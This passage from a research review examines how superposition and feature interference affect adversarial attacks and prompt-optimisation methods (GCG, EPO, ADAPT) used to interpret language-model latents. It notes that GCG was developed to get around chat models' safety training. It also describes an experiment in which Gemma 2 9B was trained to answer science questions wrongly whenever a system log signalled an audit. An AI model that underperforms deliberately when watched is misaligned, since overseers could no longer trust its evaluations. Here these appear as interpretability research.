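Stevinson and colleagues also examined what determines the overlaps by training networks on three kinds of data. In the first, all inputs were independent. In the second, classes came in pairs whose inputs tended to be active together. In the third, the classes formed a ring, and neighbours were often active together.

For each kind of data, they trained ten networks from different random starting points, then compared the tables of overlaps between class directions. With 6 classes in 2 dimensions, the average correlation between two networks' tables was 0.18 for independent data, 0.47 for paired data and 0.92 for the ring. With 90 classes in 30 dimensions, it was 0.17, 0.25 and 0.80. Strong correlations in the data thus led separate networks to learn nearly the same geometry.

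An attack built for one network also worked on a second in 5% of cases with independent data, 33% with paired data and 98% with the ring. The formula explains why attacks transfer, because if one network's directions are a rotated copy of another's, the dot products are the same and so is the best change to the input.

A strong response in a second model to an input optimised for a feature in the first may not confirm what the feature means. In these toy networks, two models trained on similar data share their interference as well as their features, so the same input could be misleading in both. None of these studies tested this with text.

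It is less clear which features end up overlapping. In the paired data, classes that were often active together became perpendicular, but *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* found that such features reinforced each other. If features that occur together become perpendicular, the neighbours that interfere with a visualisation will mostly be unrelated to the target and easy to spot, whereas if they reinforce each other, interference will bring in plausible, related subjects.

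### Side effects in image classifiers

Trained image classifiers are a harder test, because many nonlinear layers separate the pixels from the class scores. The class directions are still known, since they are the weights of the last layer. Stevinson and colleagues inserted a narrow layer just before the last layer and varied the narrow layer's width. Their main model was a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of small patches. They tested it on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small photographs sorted into 10 and 100 classes.

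Stevinson and colleagues looked at the side effects of each successful attack. For example, an attack that made the network label a truck as a car also raised the score for ships and lowered the score for horses. The class directions predict that the score for class $c$ will change in proportion to $w_c \cdot (w_t - w_s)$, where $s$ is the original class and $t$ the new one. For every attack, they calculated the correlation between the predicted and measured side effects, leaving out the original and new classes because an attack must change their scores anyway.

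| Dimensions per class in the narrow layer | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation, CIFAR-10 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| Correlation, CIFAR-100 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| Average overlap ignoring sign, CIFAR-10 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Accuracy on unchanged images, CIFAR-10 | 57.6% | 78.2% | 87.5% | 89.1% |
| Accuracy under attack, CIFAR-10 | 11.5% | 12.9% | 13.4% | 13.8% |

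As the theory predicts, the correlations fall as the layer widens and the overlaps shrink. Differences in accuracy do not seem to explain the trend, although the narrowest CIFAR-10 network is much less accurate than the others. ResNet-50, a convolutional network, stayed above 94% accuracy at every width on CIFAR-10, and its correlation still fell from 0.80 to 0.33.

Some of the fall on CIFAR-10 may come from the number of dimensions. All the class scores depend on the same vector in the narrow layer, so the measured side effects depend on which way the attack moves that vector. A random step with a positive component in the predicted direction has an average cosine with that direction of 0.64 in two dimensions, 0.26 in ten and 0.18 in twenty. The correlation in the table is not exactly this cosine, but the two are closely related. Judged against these averages, the 0.61 on CIFAR-100, where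 the narrowest layer has 20 dimensions, is better evidence than the 0.89 on CIFAR-10, where it has two.

The last row of the table is harder to reconcile with the toy results, where removing the overlap stopped the attacks completely. Widening the layer cut the average overlap to a fifth, but the network remained almost as easy to fool. Overlap at the last layer therefore helps determine an attack's side effects in these classifiers, but attacks don't depend on it to succeed. Earlier layers may also have interference, or the attacks may exploit some other weakness. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

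The effect also appeared without an inserted narrow layer. Increasing weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, made the activation vectors occupy fewer of the 384 available dimensions. As the number of dimensions needed to explain 95% of the variance fell from 29 to 6, the correlation on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.14 to 0.79. A layer's features can therefore be more crowded than its nominal width suggests. This could matter for language models too, but the experiment did not include any.

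### Does robust training remove the overlap?

If overlap between features makes models vulnerable to attack, training them to resist attacks might reduce the overlap and make them easier to visualise. Gorton and Lewis trained new toy models on equal parts ordinary and attacked inputs. At a given sparsity, these models stored fewer features per dimension than models with ordinary training. In one pair they examined closely, average interference was about twice as high in the ordinary model as in the robust one. Attacked inputs activated many overlapping features in the ordinary model but few in the robust one.

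The robust models were often harder to attack than their number of features per dimension would suggest. Gorton and Lewis suspect that some arrangements of directions are harder to attack than others, even with the same number of features. This agrees with the superhero example, where moving one direction removed that direction from the attack.

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, from August 2026, uses the same kind of toy model to test which features the robust models drop. It divides the 100 features into 30 strong ones, multiplied by 6, and 70 weak ones, multiplied by 0.2. The weak ones stand for patterns that are useful on ordinary inputs but that small changes easily destroy. The robust model dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four sparsity levels tested, while the ordinary model kept all 100 features at the two highest levels.

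The result is clear, but the design makes it likely. Attacks are limited to a tenth of the average input length, which is a limit of roughly 1 with these settings. Weak features are never stronger than 0.2, so an attack can easily erase one or create a false one. Storing weak features is therefore of little use to a model trained on such attacks, however much or little those features overlap with others. The paper also reports that the features the model dropped interfered more than the ones it kept. This finding is hard to interpret because the paper's interference matrix compares the 20 dimensions with one another instead of the 100 features.

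Evidence from trained image models is mixed. Gorton and Lewis compared versions of ResNet18, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet photographs, with different amounts of robust training. Sparse autoencoders with the same number of active latents reconstructed the more robust versions more accurately. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition, though Shi and colleagues note that nobody has tested other explanations for the lower error.

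In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) found that robust training can raise or lower the number of features a network uses. They measured each sparse autoencoder latent's share of the total activation and used these shares to calculate an effective number of features, which is ten if ten latents are used equally. In small networks that separated two classes, robust training up to doubled this number. With ten classes, it lowered the number by up to 60%. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the number fell by up to half in the early layers and rose up to fourfold in the deep layers.

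Both studies of ResNet depend on SAEs, and neither measures overlap between the model's true features. Researchers therefore can't assume that a robustly trained model has fewer overlapping features to interfere with a visualisation.

Gorton and Lewis also counted how many SAE latents were active on attacked images. In the last stage of ResNet18, ordinary images activated 126 latents on average. A one-step attack raised this only to 128, but a stronger, many-step attack raised it to 351. The larger increase would be expected if thorough optimisation activates many overlapping features. It could also occur because the SAE was trained on ordinary images and describes unusual activation vectors poorly.

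In a preliminary test on another image model, Stevinson and colleagues replaced the activation vectors of attacked images with SAE reconstructions, one layer at a time. This did not filter out the attack, which still worked on 98% or 99% of the images at three of the four layers tested and on 89% at the last.

### From changing a class to visualising a direction

Classifier attacks and feature visualisation both use optimisation to raise a readout, but they differ in which solutions count. In the class-sum task, Stevinson and colleagues counted an attack as a success only if the right answer stayed the same, so every success had to exploit an error in the network. A search for a prompt that activates a magnets feature can succeed by producing text about magnets. Interference may supply a much smaller share of the score when the search can activate the target itself, and the attack success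 rates do not measure that share.

Attacks and prompt searches also have different limits on the input. Attacks make small changes to an existing input, and the toy experiments mostly cap the sum of the squared changes, which favours mixing. A prompt search can replace the whole text but, unlike an attack on the class-sum network, it cannot adjust each piece of evidence separately.

The search method also affects how closely the result matches the predicted change. Stevinson and colleagues tried two attacks that do not use the network's gradients. In the largest toy network, one that estimates the gradient from small random changes reached a cosine of 0.79 with the predicted change, and one that tries random changes and keeps those that help reached 0.55. Ordinary gradient search reached 0.97. Prompt searches often use gradients only as a rough guide, so they may end up further from the best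 mixture of features. That could mean less interference, or just a less predictable mixture.

In *A Preliminary Investigation Into Interpretable Adversarial Attacks Through Feature Interference in Superposition*, Wilkinson and Anley describe an experiment that comes closer to visualisation. Using a small classifier of handwritten digits, they added together the images that best activated a feature for 3s and a feature for 0s, and the sum activated the features for 5s. The combined image looks roughly like a 3 laid over a 0, so anyone who found it while searching for the inputs that most activate a 5 feature could easily mislabel that feature.

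None of these experiments built an input from scratch to maximise a single readout and then measured how much of the score came from the target feature. This would be possible in the toy models, since the strength of every feature is known. In a language model, the closest equivalent is the output layer, where each direction belongs to a known token, but most visualisation is done in the middle layers.

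## How a search over prompts works and where it gets stuck

Text cannot change gradually, so most current methods for optimising prompts replace whole tokens. They use gradients to guess which replacements might help, run the model on a sample of them and keep the best. Search quality matters for interference because a search that never finds the target feature's own pattern still returns the highest-scoring text it tried.

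### Estimating the effect of a swap

A language model first looks up each token in an embedding matrix $W_E$, which has one row of numbers for every token in the vocabulary. Multiplying a one-hot vector $e$ by this matrix gives the same row, where $e$ is a list as long as the vocabulary with a 1 in the token's place and 0 everywhere else. Cardoso and colleagues explain that the multiplication, unlike the lookup, has a gradient, so backpropagation can produce a gradient for every entry of $e$.

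This gradient estimates what a swap would do. Let $g$ be the gradient of the target score with respect to the embedding at one position, and let $w_a$ and $w_b$ be the rows for tokens $a$ and $b$. Replacing $a$ with $b$ changes the embedding by $w_b - w_a$, so the estimated change in the score is

$$(w_b - w_a)\cdot g.$$

A single backward pass gives this estimate for every token at every position. For a ten-token prompt and a vocabulary of 128,000, that makes 1.28 million possible swaps. The estimate assumes that the score changes at a constant rate from $a$ to $b$. But two embeddings can be far apart, and the model's response between them is rarely linear. Search methods therefore use the gradient only to shortlist swaps.

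The basic algorithm is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which researchers developed in 2023 to find prompts that get around the safety training of chat models. It works as follows:

1. Start from a prompt, often one made of random tokens.
2. Compute the gradients and list the $k$ most promising tokens for each position.
3. Create a batch of candidates, each with one token replaced by a random choice from the shortlist.
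4. Run the model on every candidate and keep the one with the best score.
5. Repeat from step 2.

Cardoso and colleagues used GCG to optimise six ten-token prompts in parallel for 50 rounds, with 32 candidates per round and a shortlist of 512 tokens. Even if each prompt had its own 32 candidates, the run would try only 9,600 swaps.

### Evolutionary Prompt Optimisation

In January 2024, Thompson and colleagues extended GCG into Evolutionary Prompt Optimisation (EPO), the method behind their fluent prompts for Pythia 12B. EPO scores a prompt $t$ of $n$ tokens by

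$$L_\lambda(t) = f(t) - \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=0}^{n-1} H\big(m(t_{\le i}),\,t_{i+1}\big).$$

Here $f(t)$ is the target's response, and $H$ is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the language model $m$ assigns to the next token given the earlier ones. The average of $H$ is low for predictable text and high for gibberish. The fluency penalty is this average multiplied by the weight $\lambda$.

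The weight can determine which prompt scores higher. Suppose a fluent prompt has an activation of 8 and an average cross-entropy of 4, and a less fluent one has an activation of 12 and a cross-entropy of 9. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the less fluent prompt scores higher, at 11.1 to 7.6. With $\lambda = 1$, the fluent prompt scores higher, at 4 to 3. Thompson and colleagues had no reliable way to choose the best weight in advance, so EPO uses eight at once, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from 0.1 to 10.

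EPO keeps one prompt for each of eight weights. In every round, it makes 32 variants of each prompt by swapping single tokens, scores all 256 variants under every weight, and keeps the highest-scoring one for each weight. The same variant can be kept for several weights, and results were much worse when Thompson and colleagues did not allow this. This produces a range of prompts, from fluent ones that activate the target weakly to garbled ones that activate it strongly. With a single prompt and a weight of zero, EPO is the same as GCG.

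Thompson and colleagues found that both algorithms often got stuck, so EPO partly restarts every 30 rounds. It picks a weight at random between 0.667 and 6 and keeps only the prompt that is best under that weight. This sets the search back at first, but ten rounds later the prompts are usually better at every level of fluency.

The weights suit targets whose responses are about as large as the cross-entropy. Cardoso and colleagues show that latents in the later layers of Gemma 2 2B typically reach much higher activations than those in earlier layers. A given weight therefore penalises the later latents less, and a penalty of 3 may be stricter or milder in one study than in another.

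### Changing several tokens together

Some improvements require two changes at once. Thompson and colleagues give the example of an important word that takes up two tokens. Adding only half of the word makes the prompt less fluent and may not raise the activation. Adding the second half would make up for this, but a search that changes one token at a time has usually rejected the first half before it can try the second.

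Graham and colleagues added two ways of making larger changes. In EPO-Assist, OpenAI's GPT-4o receives the current prompts, ranked by activation, every 50 rounds, with instructions to look for a common pattern and write new prompts. It gets no description of the latent. EPO then refines the new prompts with its usual swaps.

EPO-Inpainting makes a larger change every 15 rounds. It keeps the quarter of the tokens with the highest activations and each of the others with a probability of 25%. LLaDA, a diffusion language model that can fill gaps using the text on both sides, then replaces the rest. In a 36-token prompt, the maximum length in these tests, this changes about 20 tokens at once.

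Each search lasted 150 rounds, so GPT-4o could contribute at most three times and LLaDA at most ten. Based on the timings that Graham and colleagues report, using GPT-4o adds about 13% to the running time and using LLaDA adds about 3%.

Neither variant checks why a text scores well. If a token produces a high activation because it expresses a feature whose direction overlaps with the target's, EPO-Inpainting will preserve it just as it would preserve a token that expresses the target.

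### Starting from a beam search

ADAPT, the method of Cardoso and colleagues, searches more thoroughly for a good starting point. It begins with a beam search, which needs no gradients. The search extends a set of short prompts with tokens that are likely under the language model, keeps the best results and extends those in turn.

ADAPT measures the latent's activation at the last token. If it added tokens only at the end, its search for a latent that responds only to "foo" would probably produce "foo foo foo", even if different text before a single "foo" would work better. ADAPT therefore also inserts tokens in the middle of the prompt.

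ADAPT then improves the prompts over 25 rounds. Each round has an equal chance of using gradient-guided token swaps, as in GCG, or swaps to tokens that the model gives a high probability at that position. The probability-based swaps need no backward pass, so ADAPT can work on more prompts in those rounds.

The prompts belong to three groups, each descended from a separate beam search. Each group keeps at least its two best prompts, and the remaining places go to the candidates with the largest improvements from any group, up to a cap per group. In EPO, by contrast, variants of one successful prompt can quickly fill the population. Separate groups also give the researcher several independent examples for the same latent.

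ADAPT's fluency penalty starts low and rises during the run. In round $r$, the weight is

$$\lambda_r = \frac{\lambda_{\max}}{1+e^{-s(r-r_{\text{mid}})}},$$

where $r_{\text{mid}}$ is the round in which it rises fastest, $s$ sets how sudden the rise is, and $\lambda_{\max}$ was 3 in the tests. The early search is thus fairly free to try improbable text.

### What each search maximises

More recently, Saini, Tang and Liu (2026), in *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent*, use EPO to look for prompts that suppress whole behaviours such as sycophancy, which is agreeing with users even when they are wrong. They obtain a direction for each behaviour in two ways. The first subtracts the average activation vector of texts without the behaviour from that of texts with it. The second adds up the encoder directions of 20 relevant SAE latents, each weighted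 by how differently it responds to the two sets of texts.

| Study | Models | Score, before any fluency penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson and colleagues | Pythia 12B | A neuron's activation, the lead of one output token over its closest rival, or the dot product of a standardised activation vector with a random direction |
| Graham and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B | A latent's highest activation over all tokens, or its average |
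| Cardoso and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | A latent's activation at the last token |
| Saini and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 3 4B | Minus the dot product with the behaviour's direction, divided by the length of the activation vector at the last token |

Some experiments with EPO have instead maximised the dot product of the activation vector with a latent's decoder direction, leaving out the SAE's bias. Every overlapping feature then affects the score from the start, because no threshold removes weak interference. Graham and colleagues report some negative activations, which are impossible after a ReLU or JumpReLU, so their search seems to have used values from before the threshold.

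Saini and colleagues score and rank prompts by their cosine with a given direction. Because the aim is to suppress the behaviour, only features with a negative overlap can raise this score through interference.

The position where the activation is measured also matters. If a latent responds to a single token, a search for the highest activation anywhere in a 36-token prompt can succeed by putting that token in any of the 36 positions, but a search that measures only the last position has to put it there.

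### How well the methods perform

Graham and colleagues selected the 205 latents in ContextBench by hand from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They chose latents that differ in how often they are active, how many different words activate them, and whether they respond to single tokens or longer passages. The detailed results cover the 102 Gemma latents and compare only prompts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9, roughly the range of human text.

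EPO-Inpainting reached a higher activation than standard EPO on 60% of these latents, with a 95% confidence interval from 50.5% to 69.6%. EPO-Assist did so on 57%, but its interval, from 47.4% to 66.3%, includes 50%, which would mean no advantage. The activation ratio, which is the prompt's activation divided by the highest found by dataset search, averaged 3.8 for EPO-Inpainting, 3.6 for EPO-Assist and 3.1 for EPO. Larger changes to the prompt seem to help modestly.

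The ranking also depends on the target. When Graham and colleagues maximised the average activation over the whole prompt instead of the highest activation, GCG beat EPO on 68% of the latents and EPO-Inpainting on 60%. They consider the highest activation the better target for their benchmark.

Cardoso and colleagues tested 486 latents from six layers of Gemma 2 2B. ADAPT reached a higher activation than GCG on 70.4% of them, than EPO on 78.6%, and than BEAST, which uses only beam search, on 84.0%. ADAPT matched or beat the others in every layer. GCG did better than BEAST in the early layers and slightly worse in the last ones. The experiment compared whole methods, so it does not show how much of ADAPT's gain comes from the starting point, the mixture of swaps or the separate groups.

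The two benchmarks seem to disagree about GCG. When the target was the highest activation, EPO beat GCG on 92% of latents in ContextBench, but GCG beat EPO on 63% in the tests by Cardoso and colleagues. Different test rules probably explain much of this disagreement. GCG does not optimise for fluency, and in ContextBench it produced a prompt within the permitted fluency range for only 80 latents. Cardoso and colleagues compared activations without such a limit. They also let GCG optimise six prompts independently and counted the best, whereas the ContextBench version optimised one prompt at a time.

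An earlier test by Thompson and colleagues is more directly relevant to interference. They drew 50 random directions at each of seven layers of Pythia 12B and used EPO to find prompts that maximised the dot product with each one. These prompts scored far higher than 1,024 random prompts, and higher than the best passages from 100 million tokens of text. When they allowed only prompts with a cross-entropy below 6, the passages scored slightly higher than EPO's prompts.

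A random direction is very unlikely to match any of the model's features, so if the readout formula describes these layers well, nearly all of the score must come from small overlaps with many features or from parts of the activation vector that no feature describes. Thompson and colleagues did not measure these contributions separately, but their result shows that a search in a language model can strongly raise the readout of a direction that probably does not represent anything.

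### How good a guide the gradients are

Cardoso and colleagues also tested whether the gradients rank swaps correctly. For 50 latents, they returned to prompts from earlier GCG runs and drew new candidates from the 1,024 highest-ranked tokens. The swaps that helped were spread almost evenly over the 1,024 ranks, whereas an accurate ranking would have put most of them near the top. A high rank therefore hardly raises the chance that a swap will help, but it sometimes marks an unusually good one, because the largest improvements did cluster at the top.

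The gradient was more informative over the whole vocabulary than over probable tokens. When Cardoso and colleagues drew tokens at random, improvements were more common among those the gradient ranked higher. But when they drew tokens to which the language model gave a high probability, some improvements came from the very bottom of the ranking. Most of these low-ranked tokens were punctuation or formatting, and a shortlist based on the gradient would have left them out.

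Saini and colleagues also ran their search without gradients, swapping in random tokens. The results were worse for every combination of their three models and three behaviours. For example, Llama 3.1 8B preferred the sycophantic answer 72% of the time without a prompt, 68% with prompts from the random search and about 50%, which means no preference on this test, with prompts from the gradient-guided search. These figures measure the model's behaviour, so they are only indirect evidence about activations.

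Both sets of results make sense if the gradient is good at ruling out most of the vocabulary but poor at ordering the remaining tokens. This matters most for latents with a narrow trigger. Suppose a latent responds only when one particular token comes last in a ten-token prompt. With 9,600 candidates drawn from a vocabulary of 128,000, a search without gradients has less than a 1% chance of trying that token in that position. The chance rises to over 80% if the token is always on a shortlist of 512, but GCG cannot find the token if it never makes the shortlist.

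### Why repeated runs disagree

A prompt is a local optimum if no single swap improves it, though a much better prompt may exist. Searches can settle at different local optima depending on where they start and which candidates they draw. Thompson and colleagues ran EPO 60 times on one neuron of Pythia 12B, with a different random start each time. The highest activation in each run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2.

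To separate the effect of the starting prompt from chance, Cardoso and colleagues ran GCG three times from a coherent prompt and three times from random tokens on each of 50 latents, chosen to include many difficult ones. For each starting prompt, they divided the range of the final activations by the latent's highest activation in the dataset. The median was 0.20, so for a latent that reaches 50 in the dataset, the highest and lowest of three runs from the same start would typically differ by about 10. The coherent start did better than the random one in 62% of comparisons.

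Cardoso and colleagues tested whether a fluency penalty helps GCG by steering the search away from gibberish that doesn't lead to higher activations. They tried penalty weights of 0.3, 1, 3 and 9, and stronger penalties lowered the activations across the whole set of latents. The penalty was fixed throughout each run, so the experiment provides little evidence about EPO's mixture of weights or ADAPT's delayed penalty.

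Starting from real text also helps keep prompts fluent. Saini and colleagues found that starting with a short phrase such as "Please answer honestly" made prompts more fluent with little loss of effect. *Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty* (2026) describes a similar approach for making texts harder to translate. Its search starts from a real text, so the penalty only has to keep the text from drifting away from normal language. The search also keeps some lower-scoring candidates at random to avoid getting stuck.

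A search over prompts can give a disappointing result because the search is poor or because no suitable text exists, and it is hard to tell which. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) uses a GCG-style search to find text that, when added to the end of the prompt, matches the effect of a steering vector, such as making a model answer in German. Finding such a suffix shows that text alone can produce the steered behaviour, but a failed search leaves both explanations open. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu's result on steered activations implies that an exact match almost never exists, so the lack of a suitable text is a real possibility.

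### Why a stalled search favours the neighbours

A stalled search probably makes interference worse. This is an inference from the readout formula and how the algorithms work, because nobody has compared interference in stalled and successful runs.

Cardoso and colleagues liken the search for a text that activates a latent to looking for a needle in a haystack when the latent responds to only one token. The target feature has a strength of zero until a candidate contains that token. Before that, the readout consists only of interference and whatever the known features leave unexplained. Some swaps still score higher because they activate features that overlap with the target. The search keeps those swaps, and if it never tries the right token, it returns a text that activates the overlapping features instead.

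Interference can also make the target harder to reach later. Suppose the target word is two tokens long and would give a readout of 8, while the current prompt gets a readout of 3 from overlapping features. Replacing a token that contributes 1 with half of the target word lowers the readout to 2, so the search picks another candidate. If the prompt had started with no interference, the half-word would not have lowered the readout, and the search might have kept it by chance until it added the other half.

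The problem should be milder for a feature that many words can express. A search for a magnet feature can make progress with "iron", "compass" or "poles", which may each activate it a little. In ContextBench, the EPO variants did have higher activation ratios on latents with a varied vocabulary than on those that respond to only a few words. But the searches for the narrow latents may not have failed. If a latent responds to one common token, the dataset already contains that token, so a search may have little room to improve on the dataset's examples.

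A stalled run can be misleading, as shown by the neuron on which Thompson and colleagues ran the search 60 times. Nearly all the prompts that activated it above 5 contained phrases like "for example", but many unrelated prompts could bring it up to 5. A run that stopped at 2.4 might not have revealed the main pattern at all. This is weaker evidence about interference itself, because the neuron is polysemantic and may genuinely respond to several features.

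A better search would find the target's own pattern more often, but it might not return a text with less interference. After finding the right token, it can still add neighbours that raise the score. Gorton and Lewis's results on image classifiers point to this risk, since their many-step attack activated far more latents than their one-step attack.

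## What optimised prompts from language models show about mixed features

Published prompts give some direct evidence of mixing, since they can show that a neuron or latent responds to several unrelated subjects. It is harder to tell from the text why a prompt contains an unexpected word, because the word may express the target feature, activate an overlapping one or have no effect.

### Two neurons in Pythia 12B

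Thompson and colleagues label neurons by layer and number, so L10.N5 is neuron 5 in layer 10. It is the neuron from the 60 EPO runs described earlier, in which almost no phrases except ones like "for example" raised its activation above 5.

The phrase can take many forms, including "eg", "so if", the Spanish "ejemplo" and the misspelling "exmaple". Some prompts combine several, as in "example f.ie." Thompson and colleagues suggest that the neuron responds more strongly to more than one such phrase. The table shows the endings of some of their published prompts.

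| End of the prompt | Activation | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| "(eg" | 5.93 | 4.95 |
| "(ie example, if" | 6.71 | 3.81 |
| "so for example" | 7.34 | 3.48 |
| "example f.ie." | 7.43 | 8.02 |
| "for EX'd example" | 8.85 | 7.25 |
| "(so for example" | 10.13 | 7.68 |
| "example," | 10.16 | 8.16 |

These prompts only partly support the suggestion. The prompt with the highest activation contains "example" only once, and "example f.ie." produces only slightly higher activation than the fluent "so for example".

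The earlier words matter too. Two prompts end in "so for example", but one reaches 7.34 and the other 10.13. The stronger one begins "Longlowball in percent apart used number", and three of the 14 prompts printed for this neuron mention percentages. Instructions about percentages often include a worked example, so "percent" may make "so for example" fit better. It could also activate a separate feature to which the neuron responds weakly, and the prompts are compatible with both explanations.

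The readout formula may explain why the behaviour changes at around 5. A neuron's activation also depends on a dot product, here with the neuron's input weights. If the "example" feature has a large dot product with these weights and many other features have small ones, the small contributions could add up to 5 but seldom to much more. This is an inference from the geometry, since Thompson and colleagues did not measure which features were active.

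A high activation does not guarantee that a neuron has a single meaning. EPO pushed neuron L3.N1000 above the 4.6 reached by the best dataset passage, but even the strongest prompts had no common subject. The neuron seemed to respond to words for components, such as "nodal" and "subsystem", to numbered list items such as "1:", and to the word "depending".

L3.N1000 may not have a main feature. If so, its mixed prompts are not strictly examples of interference, because there is no target feature for the others to interfere with. Neurons are still useful test cases because they show what a prompt looks like when several features raise the same score.

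Repetition across prompts can also mislead readers about what a neuron responds to. Thompson and colleagues ran EPO once on each of six other neurons and printed the results from most to least fluent. For L12.N2, every prompt contains "not", "escaped", "entirely" and "un", while the opening changes from "KESTON" to "TeV" to "WESTINGTON". The repeated words may be there because the neuron responds to them, but EPO makes new prompts by editing old ones, so they may also be left over from an earlier prompt that the others were all edited from. Words that recur across separate runs are better evidence.

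### Odd tokens in prompts for latents

Experiments in 2024 applied EPO to SAE latents in Gemma 1 2B, an earlier Google model. Most of the prompts resembled dataset passages that activated the same latents, but some contained tokens with no obvious connection to the latent.

One latent responds to repeated tokens. One of its strongest prompts includes "shenan", the beginning of "shenanigans", even though that token does not repeat anything. The experimenters suspected that the search selected "shenan" because of its direct logit effect, meaning that the latent's direction raises the model's score for "shenan" as the next token. Similarly, the prompt for a latent that responds to "Hmm" includes "unwarran", a token whose score that latent's direction raises.

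Gemma uses the same vectors to read tokens in and to score possible next tokens, which may explain why a token that the latent makes more likely as output also activates it as input. If the vector for "shenan" overlaps with the latent's direction, putting "shenan" in the prompt adds some of that direction to the residual stream, and whatever remains at the layer under study raises the latent's score. This would be interference, because the token's identity would raise the score of a latent that stands for repetition. The score in these experiments was a plain dot product without the SAE's bias, so even weak contributions counted.

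The experimenters did not test this explanation, and the odd tokens could have come from the fluency penalty instead. "Shenan" and "unwarran" resemble other word fragments, such as "increa", "secon" and "maneu", that kept appearing at the start of prompts in the same experiments. The model gave those recurring fragments a high probability as the first token of a text, so the penalty favoured them whatever the target was. To counter this, the experimenters put a standard chat opening before each prompt.

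A third possibility is that the tokens have very little effect. Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, used GCG to find prompts with the same effect on a model's output as a given sentence. They then removed one token at a time and measured how much the output changed. A single token usually had by far the largest effect, and most of the others had almost none. In one prompt for a small model trained on children's stories, removing the final full stop gave a score of 16.23, compared with 2.75 for "Bee" and 0.74 for "dancers", the next most influential word.

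Melamed and colleagues also found that optimised prompts use tokens that are rarer in the training data than those in natural prompts. They suggest that the model may have learned too little about these tokens, which could make them stand out during the search. These findings show that a strange token can appear in an optimised prompt without having any special connection to the target. They may not fully apply to prompts optimised for latents, because the targets in this study were the model's outputs.

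### Prompts that change a latent's label

A more serious problem arises when the whole prompt is about something unexpected. Researchers studying Gemma 1 2B first thought that latent 10681 represented something being prohibited. The optimised prompts were more about meetings, so the researchers concluded that their first interpretation was wrong.

The optimised prompts alone don't show whether the latent responds to both prohibition and meetings. The search could instead have raised the score through a meetings feature whose direction overlaps with the latent's. In that case, changing the label from "prohibition" to "meetings" would make an incomplete label wrong.

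Graham and colleagues report two more convincing cases. For one latent, the top dataset passages suggested that it responds to recent celebrities, but prompts from EPO and its variants activated it more strongly and named famous people from the past. The simpler explanation is that the latent responds to famous people in general, though a feature for historical figures could in principle overlap with it.

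The other latent mostly responds to the number "1", but it had a misleading description on Neuronpedia, a public website that collects information about SAE latents. GPT-4o had the description and the top passages, but its prompts missed the real trigger. Without either, the EPO methods found specific texts that strongly activated the latent. A short trigger like "1" also makes other subjects less likely to explain the score.

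A text that matches a latent's description may activate the latent only weakly. Across the benchmark, the prompts GPT-4o wrote from descriptions and top passages had an average activation ratio of only 0.45 within the permitted range of fluency. This doesn't mean that most descriptions are wrong, because GPT-4o couldn't use the latent's activation to refine its prompts.

Graham and colleagues argue that shortcuts in optimised prompts can be informative, because a shortcut can show that a latent responds to a particular word instead of its meaning. They inspected the results by hand to separate such cases from meaningless artefacts.

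In one task, EPO had to make "rash" a more likely ending than "sound" for a story about a politician's healthcare plan. It produced text about shingles, fever and headache, which makes the medical meaning of "rash" more likely. This shortcut shows that a search can raise a score without producing the meaning the researcher intended. It is not interference between two directions, because both meanings use the same output token. In a sample of 20 stories, EPO used a second meaning once and inserted the target word eight times.

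The best evidence that optimised prompts can recover a direction's meaning comes from a case in which the researchers already knew what the direction should represent. Graham and colleagues trained Gemma 2 9B to answer science questions wrongly whenever the prompt contained a trigger, which was a system log indicating that someone was auditing the model. When EPO searched for text that made wrong answers more likely, none of its prompts resembled these logs. The researchers then trained a linear probe, which is a direction that separates activation vectors for texts with the trigger from those without it. Prompts optimised along this direction came much closer to the logs and produced wrong answers in nearly 100% of cases. Other features may still have contributed to the score, but not enough to make the search miss the trigger.

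### What dataset search can and cannot correct

Dataset search has misled researchers too. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked at the sentences that most activated individual neurons in BERT. Within one dataset, a neuron's top sentences often shared a clear theme, but the theme changed when the researchers switched to another dataset. They found the same effect for linear combinations of neurons, which correspond to other directions in activation space.

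Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's embedding space and partly to the narrow range of sentences in common text collections. A label is therefore more reliable if it fits in several datasets.

The study shows that a direction's top sentences can share a theme that does not hold up elsewhere, so a clear theme does not prove that the direction represents that subject. Optimised prompts are not tied to a dataset, but they could also share a misleading theme. Comparing them with prompts for random directions would be a useful check, but Thompson and colleagues report only scores, not prompts, for the random directions they tried in Pythia 12B.

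The methods also differ in how far they depart from ordinary text. For L10.N5, Thompson and colleagues compared EPO's prompts with the 64 passages, from 500 million tokens, that activated it most strongly. At a cross-entropy of 4, close to the average for real text, EPO's prompts produced activations 1 to 1.5 higher than the passages did. Beyond the range of ordinary text, EPO found prompts with still higher activations, but they contained combinations such as "example f.ie." that are unlikely to occur in any corpus.

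Thompson and colleagues warn that the prompts that activate a neuron most strongly can be unrepresentative of what it usually does, and they note that researchers often look at moderately activating passages as well as the top ones. Such passages would show whether the extra subject in an optimised prompt ever activates the latent in ordinary text. If it doesn't, interference becomes more likely, but the dataset may just be too small. The experiments on latents in GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, used only about 3 million tokens for comparison, which could easily have lacked a rare but genuine trigger.

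### Are stronger prompts easier to understand?

If interference matters most at low activations, strong prompts should generally be clearer than weak ones. Cardoso and colleagues provide the only systematic ratings relevant to this prediction. They used the 50 latents from their test of repeated GCG runs, which come from the last three layers they studied in Gemma 2 2B, and added ten whose optimised prompts had an activation ratio above 1.

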